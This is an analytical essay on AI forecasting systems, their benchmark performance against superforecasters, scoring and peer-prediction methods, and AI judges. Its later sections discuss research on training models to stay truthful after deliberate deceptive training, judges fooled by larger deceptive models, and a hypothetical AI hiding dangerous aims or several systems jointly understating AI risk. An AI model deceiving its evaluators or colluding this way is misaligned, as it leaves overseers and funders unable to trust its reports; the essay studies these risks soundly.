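Most AI forecasting systems consist of a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a program that guides it through long research. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares such systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which used results up to October 2025, the superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. The institute expected AI to catch up in November 2026.

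By July 2026, a few months earlier than expected, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster, which no AI had done before.

This comparison calls for caution because the superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions that AI systems answer now. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, though Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. A separate contest on Metaculus avoids the problem of different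 questions by comparing humans and AI directly. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck, although four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams was 20 points.

AI systems also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

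Beating a market price is harder. *The copier line* compares 527 ForecastBench entries with a forecaster who copies the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the copier, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's entry from May 2026 and the superforecasters' median beat the copier when tested individually. Still, some AI traders report large profits. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange, but had by then taken all the easy profits there.

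### Where AI forecasts still fail

The questions most useful to a funder are often conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments license advanced AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, experts who spoke to Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

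Testing whether AI can predict a policy's effects is harder still, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. The institute is trying such tests in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the difference.

AI forecasters also predict AI progress poorly, as do human superforecasters. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He gives the example that in summer 2026 they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies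 were slightly too optimistic. Matching superforecasters is therefore less impressive on AI progress than on elections.

More information does not always improve AI forecasts. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave news articles to four models from 2025 that could not search the web. The articles generally improved forecasts about finance but often worsened forecasts about entertainment and technology. One model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, a research training programme, would open in March, but changed its answer to no after reading articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Current systems do their own research and may avoid such mistakes more often.

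### Cheap track records

Paying for accuracy has a different purpose when the forecaster is an AI system. The funder needs a scoring rule to choose between systems, and developers can use the same scores to train better ones. The funder doesn't have to motivate the system to do research, since it can buy the research for a few dollars.

Both uses need many questions with known answers, and AI can now supply them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read news articles and company reports and write forecasting questions about them. The agents produced 1,499 usable questions in six days, and other agents looked up the answers a few months later. About 96% of the questions were sound, and the agents resolved about 95% correctly. A careful person took 13 minutes per question, so resolving them all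 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. The questions also separated strong models from weak ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, when entries take little effort to produce, people can cheat in new ways. In a contest with ten yes-or-no questions, someone could enter 1,024 bots that together give every possible combination of confident answers, so one would be certain to get a perfect score.

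A company could also test a hundred versions of its system and advertise only the one with the best score. Suppose the versions are equally good, but luck moves each one's Brier score by about 0.1 on any question. Over 400 questions, the luckiest version would score about 0.0125 better than the average one, which is nearly three quarters of the superforecasters' old lead on ForecastBench. A funder could ask each company to name one version in advance, then score it on new questions.

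Using AI systems doesn't let researchers check forecasts about 2070 any sooner. All of the 1,499 questions were due to resolve within about three months, and results on even ten times as many would be little evidence of accuracy decades ahead. Researchers can avoid waiting by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ends, but its search results may reveal the answers. Partly for this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, casts doubt on some early claims that AI had matched human forecasters. Even a perfect test of this kind would include no past cases of humanity living with AGI.

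Alexander's reaction to a pair of forecasts shows how this gap affects funders. He asked the systems from FutureSearch and Preseen about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. People in Alexander's movement were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up on it because he doubted that the systems' skill extended to such an unusual question. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they challenged his views.

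### Peers that are copies

The two systems also gave similar answers about colds, 7% from FutureSearch and 8.8% from Preseen. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they made unrelated mistakes, but systems that run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text, are likely to share some. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of

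n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, a hundred systems are worth about 1.25 independent forecasters. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams of such systems could match each other almost perfectly and collect the full reward for a shared mistake.

Adding more systems to a team can make its forecasts worse. In the Metaculus contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals. This was far worse than the team of ten bots, probably because many of the extra bots were weak.

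Human experts who consult the same model create a similar problem for peer prediction. The two honest experts in the earlier example earned 0.28 per question under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Suppose they instead copy their answers from one AI model. The model answers "yes" as often as they did and gives both of them the same answer to 95% of questions. They would still agree 52% of the time by chance, so they now earn 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43 per question with almost no work, whether or not the model's answers are correct.

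Zhang and colleagues propose a defence:

1. The funder puts the questions to an AI model and sorts them by its answers.
2. Within each group, experts gain when they agree with a colleague on the same question.
3. They lose when their answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group.

If both experts copy a model that always gives the same answers as the funder's model, they both answer "yes" to every question in the "yes" group. Their answers then match as often on different questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Experts who do their own work still earn money when they agree in ways that the model's answers do not predict.

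The researchers tested the new score on real ratings of social media comments and chatbot answers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied an AI model, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the chatbot ratings, the new score ranked an honest worker above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement. On the comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

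The defence works best if the funder happens to use the same model as the cheats. It is designed to catch people who copy answers outright, so someone who blends real research with a model's answers might still beat it. More fundamentally, it pays only for what experts add to the AI's answers, so an expert who honestly reaches the same conclusions as the model earns nothing. That makes sense if the funder wants people's own reactions to offensive comments, but on AI risk it would discourage experts from agreeing with a model that was right.

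Language models can also extend peer prediction to essays. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), a model estimates how likely one reviewer's text is, given what another reviewer wrote. A second version also accounts for a synopsis that everyone has seen, so reviewers gain little by repeating it. The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the model's probabilities are accurate.

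### Training models to be honest without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction on the AI systems themselves. Two models, A and B, answer the same question, and a third model, which may be much weaker, predicts B's answer before and after seeing A's. Model A then earns

ln(probability of B's answer after seeing A's) − ln(probability of B's answer before)

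If A's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, A earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer gives the weak model evidence about the truth, which helps it predict other honest answers.

To test this, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that computed the scores was about 60 times smaller. Training on direct verdicts from a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well. The questions covered 85 subjects, including mathematics and law. All had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

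The theory behind the method requires either that the models share the same starting beliefs or that the pool of models is large and varied enough. It also doesn't cover cases where several models deceive together. In the training experiment, the peers were four copies of one model, and the researchers had told only one of them to deceive. If all four had sincerely shared a mistake, their answers would still have helped to predict one another. Peer prediction has the same weakness with human experts, but it may be worse with AI because so few companies build the leading models.

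### AI judges

An AI judge could solve some of the problems the Future Fund's critics identified. It could read every essay and record a credence before and after each one. The funder could use a fresh copy for each essay, so the order would not matter. Entrants with access to the same model could repeat the test, whereas nobody can check whether a human judge has privately changed their mind.

If the test can be repeated, authors can also rehearse for it. A funder could reduce this risk by publishing a cryptographic hash of the model name and instructions before the deadline, and revealing the model and instructions only afterwards.

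Copies of an AI model can agree on how a question resolved and all be wrong. Bosse and colleagues resolved their questions with three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, two of which had identical instructions. Those two disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 or more. All three copies had a bias against annulling questions, partly because they accepted search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. On their own, they would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. A human expert annulled 3 of a random 100, which suggests that about 45 of the full set were faulty. A different model, Claude Opus 4.5, broke ties and annulled five.

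Other researchers have found that AI judges can favour longer answers, answers that resemble their own, or whichever answer comes first. A funder can correct for the effect of order by swapping the answers, but may not know about every bias. The debate experiments also showed that weaker AI judges can become less accurate after hearing both sides.

Judges are least reliable when the author is much more capable than they are. Qiu and colleagues found that AI judges did worse than random guessing at identifying honesty when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the judge's size. If many essays are deceptive, a funder that screens them with a cheap model while entrants write with the best one available might do better to pick finalists by lottery.

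Peer prediction cannot replace AI judges everywhere. Hossain and colleagues rejected it for checking submissions to Evidence Markets because its guarantees do not hold when the people checking the evidence have also bet on the result.

### AI systems on the risk from AI

Astral Codex Ten argues that AI forecasters have an advantage over prediction market traders because the AIs "aren't after your money". That is a fair point for questions about elections or the common cold. But when the question is whether AI will escape human control, the system's developer has a commercial interest in the answer. The system itself may also have an interest in the answer if it has acquired its own aims.

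Suppose a judge thinks there is a 15% chance that a system is hiding dangerous aims, and the system writes an essay arguing that AI like itself is safe. An honest system would write such an essay 80% of the time, and a deceptive one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the essay should raise the judge's estimate slightly, to 17%. A warning that AI like itself is dangerous should instead lower the estimate to about 4%. A deceptive system that understood this would also issue warnings, and if it did so as often as an honest one, the judge could learn nothing about its aims from either conclusion.

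The judge can still learn from evidence in the essay that others can check, such as an experiment they can repeat. A human expert with shares in an AI company presents a similar problem, but a funder can ask about the shares, whereas nobody can yet reliably learn an AI system's aims by asking it.

Using models from several developers as authors, critics and judges would make it harder for one company's interests to influence the result. It would help less if many systems had the same reason to play down the risk. Each system's answer would then help to predict the others', so peer prediction could reward them all for understating the risk.
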